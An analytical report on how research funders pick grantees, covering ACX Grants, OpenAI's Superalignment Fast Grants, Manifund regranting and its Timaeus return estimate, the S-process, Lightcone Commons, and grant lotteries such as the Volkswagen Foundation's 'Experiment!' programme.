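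The biologists could also miss problems outside biology. They recommended one project with sound science, but an investor friend of Alexander's asked why the incubator that had backed the team was no longer funding it. The incubator was known for funding its teams well, so it had probably lost faith in this one. Alexander had nearly run into adverse selection without knowing to look for it. Some of his experienced reviewers took the same reasoning further. They advised him to reject excellent applicants because a better-suited funder would surely have taken them if they deserved it, but if every funder thinks this way, nobody funds those applicants.

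Alexander hardly tested his judgment on alignment research in that first round, because he sent the AI proposals to the Long-Term Future Fund, a more experienced and better-funded grantmaker that had offered to fund every good one. In the second round he had to pass over several alignment proposals because he could not fully evaluate them, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) pointed the applicants to OpenAI.

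Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) follows 73 projects from the two rounds, which together cost about $3 million. At least 17 grantees sent no update, though many update requests had landed in spam folders and Alexander could trace some of the projects himself. Two grantees returned the money, one after finding the research harder than expected.

The clearest success was Manifold, a prediction market (a site where people bet on future events). Its founders received $20,000, built a site with over 150,000 markets and went on to start the funding platform Manifund. Another grant, of $90,000, paid for a year of an Australian lobbyist's time before Alexander knew what he should work on. It led to Good Ancestors, a group that has testified on AI safety to the Australian Senate. Alexander thinks the group's influence on the government is alone worth much of what both rounds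 cost, though he notes that lobbyists are good at sounding successful.

Other projects stalled. A group making open-source vaccines received $100,000 but mostly fizzled out, which Alexander thinks he should have predicted. A wiki about forecasting became inactive. A campaign for a new voting method in Seattle lost to a rival reform that the city council had proposed in response, and he couldn't decide whether to call that a success.

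A few grants unintentionally helped people move into AI safety. A statistician who received $100,000 to automate part of the review of drug trials switched to studying the internals of AI models after GPT-4 appeared. A doctoral student received $5,000 for the costs of interviewing for professorships and now leads AI safety research at a university. The universities were already covering some of his costs, so he might well have got the job without the grant.

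Alexander drew mostly humbling conclusions about his ability to pick projects. When he liked an idea but could not see how it would pay off, he was nearly always right to doubt it. People with strong credentials usually did better than the small, scrappy ventures he had hoped to discover, although he did find one in Manifold. Applicants who wrote well and answered quickly tended to succeed. He was least sure about the science grants, because he could count the papers but not tell whether they had changed anything. These are useful hunches, but he formed them after seeing the results and only from projects he had funded.

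Alexander also tried a rough financial check. Companies that grew out of the grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor usually gets about 5 per cent, which would be $2.5 million. Only a fifth of the grants went to would-be companies, so if the charitable four-fifths did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. He doesn't treat this as a real number, and much of the value came from one company. The estimate also includes whatever the grantees would have built without him.

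Alexander could have made a better comparison by asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress anyway, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested. Their answers would have shown both what the grants added and which good projects the reviewers had missed. About 500 first-round applicants had given him permission to publish their proposals, so he already had a list of people to ask.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

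In December 2023, OpenAI borrowed the name for an alignment programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*. OpenAI, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could ask for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could win a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

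The programme was fast only by the standards of large grants. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to OpenAI's programme page, and the company promised answers within four weeks of the deadline, so someone who applied on the first day could wait three months. But with grants of up to $2 million, a few weeks of review would do much less harm than a bad choice.

OpenAI made the reviewers' job easier by naming the directions it liked best, including weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to do better than the supervisor could), interpretability, and using AI to help people check the work of other AI systems. The list gave reviewers some of the guidance that the COVID-19 requirement had given those at Fast Grants. But researchers disagreed about whether these were the right problems, and OpenAI's own team was already working on them.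 The company said it welcomed many other directions, but an applicant who thought the whole list mistaken had less reason to expect a sympathetic reading.

The results are hard to trace. One grantee was Yu Meng of the University of Virginia, who works on new training methods for aligning very capable systems. Forbes put him on its 30 Under 30 Asia list for 2025, citing his research on AI reasoning and responsible development. This suggests that OpenAI chose a promising researcher, but not that his success depended on the grant. In May 2024, about two months after the promised decision date, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left and the company dissolved the team, so the people with the most reason to follow up the grants were gone. OpenAI later helped to fund the Alignment Project, a competition with two stages of review.

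### What a quick decision leaves out

Rejected applicants learn very little from a fast programme. A reviewer with a few minutes per proposal has no time to explain its flaws, whereas the Alignment Project gave shortlisted applicants four weeks of help. Alexander warned that he had turned down some good projects only because he couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them, so other funders should read little into such a rejection. To give rejected applicants another chance, he sent some proposals to investors and wealthy donors and offered to publish the rest. According to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024), applicants without a direct grant could enter an impact market, in which investors fund projects in the hope that a funder will later reward the successful ones.

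Fast programmes also check less before they pay. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and advocacy groups, cites a 2020 Washington Post article in which several scientists doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies. Fast Grants did some of its checking after the award, through monthly updates, public papers and a closer look before later grants. This works best when early results are informative. More reviewers can also help, but only to a degree. Alexander's evaluators for his 2025 round included three AI specialists, who helped choose grants such as $15,000 to train language models to report how they make decisions. But Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that he still rejected some of the 654 applications because nobody could examine them closely enough.

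The hardest loss to repair may be the applicants whom nobody on the panel knows. Individual regrantors can decide even faster than a panel, but they too find it easiest to judge people they have met. The Fast Grants founders hoped to find good work outside the most prestigious universities and gave no credit for an applicant's institution, but a large share of the grants went to the top twenty universities. Alexander and OpenAI opened their programmes to people without university posts, which let in more strangers but gave reviewers less information to judge them by. Alexander found that when he lacked expertise he relied on credentials and on other funders' approval, as everyone else did. One of his best grants went to Innovate Animal Ag, a charity that promotes technology to improve farm animals' lives. Its founder had been to Yale and worked at Google. Open Philanthropy was already paying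 for some of the charity's work, and Alexander still doesn't understand why it needed his money.

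## Letting individuals hold the budget: regranting and the S-process

Scott Alexander passed over some alignment proposals because he could not find anyone qualified to judge them. In a regranting programme, the donor first looks for people who already know part of the field, then gives them the money to grant. The S-process also depends on individual judges, but it splits the cost of projects that several of them want to fund.

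### Why one convinced person might be enough

A written application leaves out much of what matters about a young researcher. Supervisors and former colleagues know more, such as who did the hard part of a joint paper and who gives up when an experiment fails. Each of them can probably name only a few excellent projects, but a full-time grantmaker has to place far more money and ends up funding weaker ones. Manifund (2026) therefore expects many people's first $100,000 of grants to be better spent than a professional's last $100,000.

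Individuals can also offer money to people who haven't applied for any. In October 2023 Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was wondering whether to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, thought it absurd that Long was hesitating and paid $7,200 for five weeks of his research. Long would otherwise have spent that time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised over $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Few panels would consider a $7,200 proposal, because reviewing it would cost too much relative to the grant.

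With separate budgets, an odd idea also needs fewer supporters. Suppose five judges, deciding independently, each have a 20 per cent chance of recognising a good project and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly liking a bad one. If a grant needs three of the five votes, a good project has a 6 per cent chance of being funded. If any judge can fund it alone, its chance is 67 per cent. A bad project's chance also rises, from about 0.1 per cent to 23 per cent.

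In a pool of 10 good projects and 90 bad ones, the five separate budgets would therefore pay for about 6 more good projects than the committee, along with 20 more bad ones. The donor comes out ahead if a success is worth more than about 4.3 times the cost of a grant, and funders of high-risk research hope for far more than that. (This assumes that a bad project only wastes money, although a lone judge can also approve one that does harm.)

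The advantage disappears if the judges all think alike. Five people who always agree would recognise the same 20 per cent of good projects, whether they voted or held separate budgets. Manifund therefore looks for regrantors in different cities, subjects and kinds of organisation. But Manifund (2025) notes that many of that year's regrantors had received money from earlier regrantors. Judges and grantees come from the same circle, so the judges may well overlook the same outsiders.

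### From the FTX Future Fund to Manifund

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made regranting popular in AI safety in 2022. It gave people budgets to make grants with and kept their names private. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund closed before it could find out how most of its grants had turned out.

The fund kept regrantors' names private so that people would not behave differently around them. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, asked others in AI safety what had gone wrong. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, answered that he respected the reasons for secrecy but thought it might not have worked. Young had heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors anyway, and that at least one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and include no names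 or amounts. Chen, who runs a regranting programme himself, thought the major mistakes were good grants that nobody made, but nobody in the discussion had figures.

Favouritism is hard to remove from regranting because regrantors get their private knowledge from personal ties. Manifund would rather see the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger fund people he mentors than fund MATS, the training programme through which he mentors them, because the researchers have less money and are less visible than MATS. Hubinger surely knows their abilities better than a panel would, but he also has more reason to want them to succeed. Young suggests letting people bet on which evaluators will turn out to have hidden an important conflict of interest.

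Manifund names its regrantors and publishes each grant with the reasons for it. It has run the programme every year since 2023. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million, an average of roughly $154,000 each. Manifund suggests grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and can get the money to a grantee within a week. It asks regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work. It mostly avoids inviting people who already make grants elsewhere, since they could often fund the same projects with other money.

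Manifund hopes to raise $5 million for 2026. It might give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and another 20 people $50,000 each to start with. Regrantors who judge grants well would then control more money over time, much as successful investors do. For this to work, Manifund has to identify them within a year or two.

So far Manifund has mostly pointed to successes. Its 2026 appeal to donors lists six, taken from the top of an AI model's ranking of its past grants. They cost about $741,000, a seventh of the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting. The money could have made more difference in some cases than in others. Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, and went on to build tools that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, received $335,000, but only after other funders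 had given it $2 million. Manifund publishes all its grants, so an outsider could check what became of the remaining six-sevenths of the money.

### Did one grant pay for the whole programme?

Manifund's boldest claim concerns the first item on that list. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside AI models during training. That autumn the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000. Both funders gave more in 2024, and Coefficient Giving added $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient.

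Manifund (2026) works out what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant and compares that amount with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

*$160 million × 20% = $32 million*

*$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53*

*$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million*

Since Manifund's regranting has cost $5.2 million in total, this one grant would have more than paid for all of it.

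The calculation leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that each year's donations form a single funding round and that Timaeus sells the same share of itself, *f*, in every round. If investors paid $599,700 for that share in 2023 and $32 million for it in 2026, the whole organisation became 53 times as valuable. But a start-up raises money by issuing new shares, so the earlier investors own less of it after each round. They keep a fraction 1 − *f* of their holding each time, and Timaeus had three more rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026:

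*return = 53 × (1 − f)³*

Young start-ups often sell about 20 per cent of the company in a round. At that rate the first investors would keep 51 per cent of their original holding. Their return would fall to about 27 times, and the $143,000 would be worth $3.9 million. Once *f* exceeds about 12 per cent, the grant no longer covers the cost of the programme.

The 20 per cent credited to Timaeus matters just as much, and it is a guess. Judging by the founding team, Manifund thought about half of Resolution came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. It chose 20 per cent to be conservative, since one of the founders from the institute might deserve much of the credit. The value of the $143,000 under different assumptions would be:

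| Share of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | Dilution ignored | 10% sold each year | 20% sold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $5.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $13.9 million | $9.8 million |

Correcting for dilution therefore doesn't refute Manifund's claim that the grant paid for the programme. Someone who gives Timaeus half the credit for Resolution can still accept the claim after the correction, while someone who gives it a tenth would reject the claim even without the correction.

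But a deeper problem with using the $160 million at all is that Coefficient's grant pays for research that Resolution has yet to do. Investors who pay more for shares in a start-up, by contrast, are betting their own money on its profits. If Resolution learns nothing useful, the money will have been wasted, but by Manifund's method it would still be a 53-fold return. Follow-on funding is also partly a response to earlier funding. Manifund itself says that two regrantors' public comments probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

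The method also gives Manifund no credit for being first, which is supposed to be the main advantage of regranting. Because it treats all 2023 donations as one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's later $455,000 also grows 53-fold, to $24 million. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, says the early money let the group start months sooner. He does not say that Timaeus would never have existed without it, and another funder did offer three times as much within months. So the grant's main effect may have been to let Timaeus start months sooner.

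Manifund thinks a few months can matter a great deal, and cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. That company could use its lead to make its systems safer at the most dangerous moment. Starting a project three months earlier in 2023, however, helps only if somebody then needs a result that would otherwise have come too late.

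Manifund also chose this example after seeing how it turned out. Comparing its value with the cost of the whole programme partly corrects for this, because the $5.2 million includes the failures, and investors judge venture capital funds the same way. But a donor wants to know whether the next $5 million will pay for another Timaeus. One success is very little evidence about that, especially since a programme without one would not have published the calculation.

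### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

When several people with separate budgets like the same project, each would rather wait for someone else to pay, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". The S-process deals with this by asking evaluators what each further dollar to a project would be worth and using software to calculate who pays. The value of each further dollar normally declines as a project gets more money, because the first dollars might pay for its only researcher and later ones for a nicer office.

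Suppose Ann and Ben each have $40,000 to give and are considering a laboratory, a book and a training course. They rate each successive $10,000, whoever provides it:

| | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ann: book | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ann: course | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben: book | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
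| Ben: course | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The software has them take turns placing $10,000 where they think it will do the most good. Ann starts with the laboratory (10). Ben could give it a second $10,000 (7) but prefers the course (9). Ann then gives the laboratory its second $10,000 (8), and Ben gives it a third (6). A fourth would be worth only 4 to either of them, so Ann turns to the book (7) and Ben goes back to the course (5). On the last turn, Ann gives the book another $10,000 (5) and Ben adds to the laboratory (4).

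The laboratory gets $40,000, half from each of them. Ann gives another $20,000 to the book, and Ben gives another $20,000 to the course, although Ann thinks the course is worthless. A committee that required enthusiasm from both would have funded only the laboratory. Ben's contribution to the laboratory also leaves Ann more money for the book. On her own, she would have given the laboratory $30,000 and had only $10,000 left.

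Real rounds use more people and smaller steps, and the donors also rate the evaluators in the same way. A donor might trust Ann most with the first $100,000 but prefer to give the next $100,000 to Ben. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its grant amounts come from the numbers that donors and evaluators enter. An evaluator could still cheat by understating the value of a shared favourite so that others pay for it. Lightcone Commons, which also uses the S-process, calls its rule for splitting costs imperfect but good enough.

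In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants ran separate rounds at the same time, with similar applicants but different evaluators. Jaan Tallinn was the largest donor to both. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightspeed used about five evaluators, chosen for their reasoning ability and their networks. Comparing the two groups' ratings of the same applicants would show how much a grant depends on who judges it. If the groups mostly agreed, a second one would add little, but if they disagreed, the donor would learn that many of the rejected applicants had lost mainly through bad luck.

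### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Half was for the main track, which had six evaluators. Two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, had three evaluators each, and separate rounds covered climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Applications for the main track closed on 22 April, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations in September.

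Individuals called speculators can move faster. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers gives them budgets, and most of the projects they approve receive money within a month. The fund set up these speculation grants for urgent needs, but they have also become the usual way into the main round. Over 95 per cent of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had already received one. A single speculator can therefore get a project into the round, while evaluators can admit a project that no speculator has funded but rarely do.

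Even so, the evaluators had trouble keeping up. *SFF is very suboptimal* is a public complaint by one of the six main-track evaluators. The organisers had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each for interest, which would have left about 20 seconds for each. The applications were so long that evaluators often relied on AI summaries, and the critic thinks he read none in full.

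His more serious complaint is that the ratings often didn't match what the evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator had entered curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them when the critic objected. An evaluator who thought he might be the one described replied that the figure made more sense in context, but he endorsed the criticism overall. In an ordinary meeting, someone who misjudged how much a project could use might be corrected before the vote. The S-process turns the curves directly into grants, so a badly drawn curve can change where a lot of money goes before anyone notices.

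The critic also says evaluators paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money and whether other funders would support them. Evaluators change from year to year, and nobody is responsible for following an applicant over time. Most evaluators had never done the work before and received little training.

The head of the company that runs the process replied in the comments that evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but form opinions on only 50. They could divide the rest of the work among themselves. According to the edit log, the software had cut or reverted one of the critic's notes in four cases, and he promised to send the critic the changes so that the critic could restore the earlier versions. Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, so some applicants had not waited five months for money.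 He defended the long application form by arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless proposals, which would take evaluators' time away from careful ones.

The reply corrects some details but doesn't resolve the main problem, which is how little time evaluators had for each proposal. Thirty hours spread over 200 proposals is nine minutes each, hardly more than the four to eight minutes spent by reviewers at Fast Grants, which answered its first winners within two days. If evaluators had spent all 30 hours on the 50 proposals they had to rate, they would have had 36 minutes for each and no time for meetings or for skimming the others.

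The critic still thought the fund did much more good than harm, and he guessed that its choices were worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. He wrote before the donors had decided, so he relied on past rounds and on how the process worked. One commenter couldn't recall another case of a foundation's grantmaker publicly explaining why the foundation was doing a poor job. Temporary evaluators have less to lose by complaining than permanent staff, although one of them said the fund had asked him to hold off writing about his main concern until it settled a policy in September.

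### Lightcone Commons and grantmaking.ai

The critic hoped that the fund's donors would switch to Lightcone Commons if it proved better. Oliver Habryka, who had helped develop the S-process software, launched the platform in the summer of 2026, with Tallinn among the first donors. According to Lightcone Commons, it would run a round every three months and distribute about $20 million in the first. By mid-November it had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. The projects have had the money for a few weeks at most, so the report can't yet show whether the evaluators chose well.

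Habryka changed much of what the critic had complained about. Applicants answer four questions and can edit their answers later. Evaluators may ignore subjects they don't know, and a project doesn't need a speculation grant to enter. Any evaluator can recommend a project that never applied, and nobody can veto a recommendation. Donors see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money, and they can bring their own evaluators.

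Evaluators earn 2 per cent of whatever donors give on their advice, so they would share $400,000 in a $20 million round. The fee pays for evaluation time, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators found too short. But it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like, since an evaluator whose advice no donor follows earns nothing.

The platform has its own version of speculation grants. Suppose a donor gives someone a budget for immediate grants, and that person sends $10,000 to a new project. If the next round awards the project $50,000, $10,000 of that refills the person's budget and the project gets the other $40,000. People can keep reusing the same money if they pick projects the evaluators later support, but they will run out if they back projects the evaluators reject, unless a donor steps in. This rewards good judgment quickly if the evaluators are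 right, but if the evaluators share a blind spot, it takes money away from the people who could have corrected it. Habryka therefore encourages donors to top up the budgets of people whose grants only just missed the cut or later turn out well.

Specialised funds have begun to use the platform too. The research organisation Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund whose applicants also enter the general round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Max Harms manages a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. He plans to make very small grants on Lightcone Commons. He has also given $75,000 in prizes for work already done (Harms, 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). He deliberately passed over famous names and said the awards reflected "only my single perspective". Prizes for finished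 work don't require the judge to predict whether a project will succeed, but they don't support researchers while they are doing the work.

Another site, grantmaking.ai, is building a public database of AI safety projects that need money, where experienced reviewers explain their favourites. It planned a first round with Manifund of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and hoped to give about that much every month if the round went well. The applications, reviews and decisions were all to be public. The organisers want people who review well to get their own regranting budgets. A newcomer could then earn a budget by making good public predictions, without already knowing a donor. But a reviewer who expects to need a favour from an applicant later may not want to criticise the project in public.

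## Screening proposals and then drawing lots

Advocates of grant lotteries think reviewers can weed out bad proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones, so a funder with more good proposals than it can fund may as well draw lots among them. Donors who give budgets to regrantors, by contrast, are betting that some people can spot good projects that others miss.

In *Research Funding*, the microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016) made the case to the NIH for screening proposals and then drawing lots. They reanalysed grants that had scored in the top fifth and found that the scores predicted later productivity barely better than chance. They called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". They wanted panels to pick two or three times as many proposals as the budget could fund and let a computer choose the winners at random. Applicants who lost would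 enter the next draw four months later without rewriting their proposals.

In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018), the philosopher of science Shahar Avin relies on an Australian study of 2,705 medical proposals. Its statisticians simulated many alternative panels by redrawing at random from the scores each proposal had received. Avin reports that 9 per cent of the proposals always won, 61 per cent never did, and 29 per cent won with some panels and lost with others. He likens the panels' treatment of that last group to a random number generator. Applying to the same agency also took a lot of time. In 2012, applicants spent about 550 working years on their proposals, and four-fifths of them failed. But the argument for a lottery is limited, because chance mattered only for the three proposals in ten on which the simulated panels disagreed.

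Avin also thinks lotteries would help unusual ideas. Reviewers judge from past experience, which is a poor guide to projects unlike any they have seen. A draw gives such projects the same chance as familiar ones if they pass the screen. In the computer models Avin cites, scientists funded partly at random explore a wider range of projects, though the funder loses some of the benefit of expert judgment.

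A draw might also save applicants work. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant competition as a contest in which everyone spends time and only the winners get anything back. If a grant is worth a hundred days' work to a researcher, she has reason to spend dozens of days polishing a proposal that would otherwise just miss the funding line. In a draw, she competes only for a ticket. If one ticket in ten wins, a ticket is worth about ten days' work to her, and she should spend no more than that on it. So when grants become scarcer, applicants put less effort into getting a ticket. Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data that tested this.

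### Where to put the draw

In an open draw, every proposal that passes a quality screen has the same chance of funding. In a tie-break draw, reviewers rank proposals as usual and draw lots only among those too close to the funding line to separate. In a lottery-first scheme, applicants send a short note, and only the winners of the draw write full proposals for review. The table compares the designs for an imaginary funder with 1,000 applicants and 100 grants.

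| Design | Full proposals | What goes into the draw | Lots drawn | Who picks the grantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open draw | 1,000 | 600 that pass the screen | 100 | Chance |
| Tie-break draw | 1,000 | 30 nearest the funding line | 10 | Reviewers pick 90, chance picks 10 |
| Lottery-first | 300 | 1,000 short notes | 300 | Reviewers pick 100 of the 300 |

Most funders that use lots have chosen an open draw, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The Swiss National Science Foundation prefers to use lots only to break ties. Its statisticians estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, and proposals whose range crosses the funding line enter the draw. They use narrow ranges to keep the draw small, according to *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021). In one set of Swiss fellowship decisions, described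 in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, panels drew lots for only 8 of 134 applications.

Tie-breaks are the easiest draws to defend, because nobody loses to a clearly weaker proposal, but they also change the least. Reviewers still have to read and rank every proposal, and an idea that most of them dislike scores too far below the funding cutoff to enter the draw. An open draw gives that idea a chance if reviewers at least consider it acceptable. Only a lottery-first scheme spares most applicants the work of writing a full proposal.

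### The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!"

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, combined a jury with an open draw. Its "Experiment!" programme ran from 2013 to 2021 and funded 183 daring projects in the natural sciences, engineering and the life sciences, according to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. Each project could receive up to €120,000 for up to 18 months. Applicants described their idea anonymously in at most three pages. The programme's evaluators, Röbbecke and Simon (2023), add in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* that the foundation did not want to see preliminary results and accepted failure as a possible outcome. The jurors, eight to ten generalists, were also anonymous, so review was double-blind.

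For the first four rounds the jury chose all the winners. From 2017 the foundation's staff shortlisted 80 to 120 proposals, and the jury picked the best 15 to 20 and rejected any it thought unfundable. The foundation then put all the fundable proposals, including the jury's picks, into a lottery drum and drew as many as the jury had picked, while its legal adviser watched. Because the jury's picks stayed in the draw, the drawn projects were a random sample of everything the jury considered fundable.

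Walsweer describes the first draw in *Give Chance a Chance*. The foundation received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. The jury rejected 34 and chose 17 of the remaining 85, one of them because a juror played a "wild card" that overrode the other jurors. The foundation then drew 17 of the 85 by lot. The jury had already chosen five of these, so the draw added 12 projects and brought the total to 29 grants.

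In Röbbecke and Simon's survey of grantees, women made up 8 of 48 respondents from the jury-only years, or one in six, and 19 of 75 from the first three lottery rounds, or about one in four. The difference is about 9 percentage points with a margin of error of 14, so it could be due to chance. Jurors couldn't see applicants' names in either period, so there was little open sexism for the draw to remove. The foundation attributes the increase to the draw helping early-career researchers, a group with a larger share of women.

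The foundation's answer to sceptics is that quality did not suffer. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, told Knoke that 60 per cent of projects had produced publications both among the jury's choices and among those drawn by lot. Knoke doesn't give the size of either group, but Röbbecke and Simon's figures set an upper limit. The foundation made 117 grants in the four lottery rounds, about half of them by lot, so each group had about 58 projects at most. The margin of error on the difference between the two rates is then:

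*1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/58 + 1/58)) ≈ 0.18*

That is 18 percentage points either way, or about 22 if the comparison covers only the 75 people who answered the survey in those years. The result is therefore consistent with both methods working equally well, but also with 69 per cent of the jury's choices leading to publications and only 51 per cent of the others doing so. To show that the rates were within 5 points of each other, the foundation would have needed about 740 projects in each group, which would have taken about fifty rounds at the rate it was making grants.

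Publishing something is also a low bar for a scientist with €120,000. A routine paper counts as much as one that opens a new field, while a bold project that fails may count for nothing. Major discoveries are too rare for groups this small to show whether the jury could identify them. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, a summary of a talk that Bischler gave in 2025, reports that patents and effects on careers were also very similar, but these comparisons involve the same small groups.

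The comparison doesn't measure additionality, meaning what happened only because of the funding, since both groups received money. The draw had created a control group for measuring it. In 2017 alone, 56 proposals that the jury thought fundable lost the draw, and they differed from the 12 winners only by chance. Röbbecke and Simon write that a survey of rejected applicants would have been informative, but they lacked the resources for one.

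Mutz and Daniel (2023) discuss a stricter way to compare selection by jury with selection by lottery, which they borrow from medicine. A doubly randomised preference trial first splits patients at random into those who may choose their treatment and those who are assigned one at random. For grants, this would mean splitting the shortlist at random into two groups, then letting the jury choose from one and drawing lots in the other.

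### New Zealand and the British Academy

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots in 2013, four years before the Volkswagen Foundation. Its Explorer Grants pay NZ$150,000 over up to two years for ideas that could transform health research. Three panel members read each anonymous proposal and vote yes or no on whether it is potentially transformative and workable. If two say yes, the proposal enters the draw, which is run in a spreadsheet.

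*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that the panels turned down 308 of 394 applications between 2013 and 2019, and that the council funded 56 of the remaining 86. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every proposal that passed, so it didn't need to draw lots. Most applicants were rejected in an unusually strict review and never reached the lottery, so the draw could not correct any bias the panels had against unorthodox ideas.

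In Liu and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters of the applicants who answered said the draw had not reduced the time they spent on their proposal, while only 16 per cent said it had. This is only weak evidence against Gross and Bergstrom's theory. About two in three proposals in the draw were funded, so a place in it was worth nearly as much as a grant, and applicants still had to impress a panel to get one.

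The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used an open draw since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. It expected the simpler process to reduce the work for assessors and applicants, but the number of applicants rose from about 600 per round to over 1,100 in the latest round covered by its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The draw seems to have caused the increase. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimated that the draw attracted about 500 extra applicants a year.

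Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13 per cent of applicants before the change and 19 per cent afterwards. Their share of the grants rose from 11 to 17 per cent. In both periods they won a slightly smaller share of grants than of applications, so the draw seems to have changed who applied more than it changed their chances of success. That may still matter to a funder that wants applications from people it doesn't know, whom quick panels and regrantors tend to miss.

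### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

A German foundation for innovation in university teaching drew lots before reviewing full proposals. In 2024 its Freiraum programme had €50 million for projects of up to €400,000 each. The foundation received 6,033 notes of up to 1,500 characters and found 5,792 of them eligible. It drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers read the 461 that arrived, and the foundation funded 152.

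*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) compared the two lottery years with 2022, the programme's first year. Women's share of the funded projects rose from 38 per cent to about 47 per cent, but the number of women with grants fell from about 89 in 2022 to 72 in 2024 because the foundation funded fewer projects. The study used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in the expected direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, the rise in women's share would not be statistically significant in either year.

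The comparison year, 2022, was also unusual. The foundation took the first 600 proposals to arrive and then closed the form, which favours people who can write a proposal at short notice. So the lottery may have done better than first-come, first-served submission without being any better than ordinary review.

Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 round cost everyone involved €4.2 million in working time, 68 per cent less than the €13.1 million that full proposals from the start would have cost. They simulated the higher figure from applicants' own estimates of their hours and of how likely they would have been to write a full proposal anyway, and only about one applicant in six answered the survey. It is still hard to doubt that the round saved time, since most applicants never wrote a full proposal. But even the short notes took almost 11 hours each, counting help from colleagues.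 At that rate the notes took about 62,000 hours in total and the full proposals about 33,000, so a funder that asked for even less at the start could save much more.

The saving has a drawback that matters especially for high-risk research. A brilliant idea had the same chance of reaching a reviewer as a foolish one, about 9 per cent. If a field produces one outstanding proposal a year, this design will usually reject it unread. Luebber and colleagues could not judge the proposals' quality because they were not allowed to read them, although reviewers said it was about what they had expected. The programme funded teaching, where missing the single best idea may matter less than in research.

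### Complaints about drawing lots

Many scientists object that a draw is arbitrary. At a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference, critics insisted that quality must decide who gets money. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, a funder should not reject a proposal while funding a clearly weaker one, but an open draw can do this. The usual answer is to fund the outstanding proposals outright and draw lots among the rest. Ten respondents in New Zealand suggested this approach, and the Volkswagen Foundation used it.

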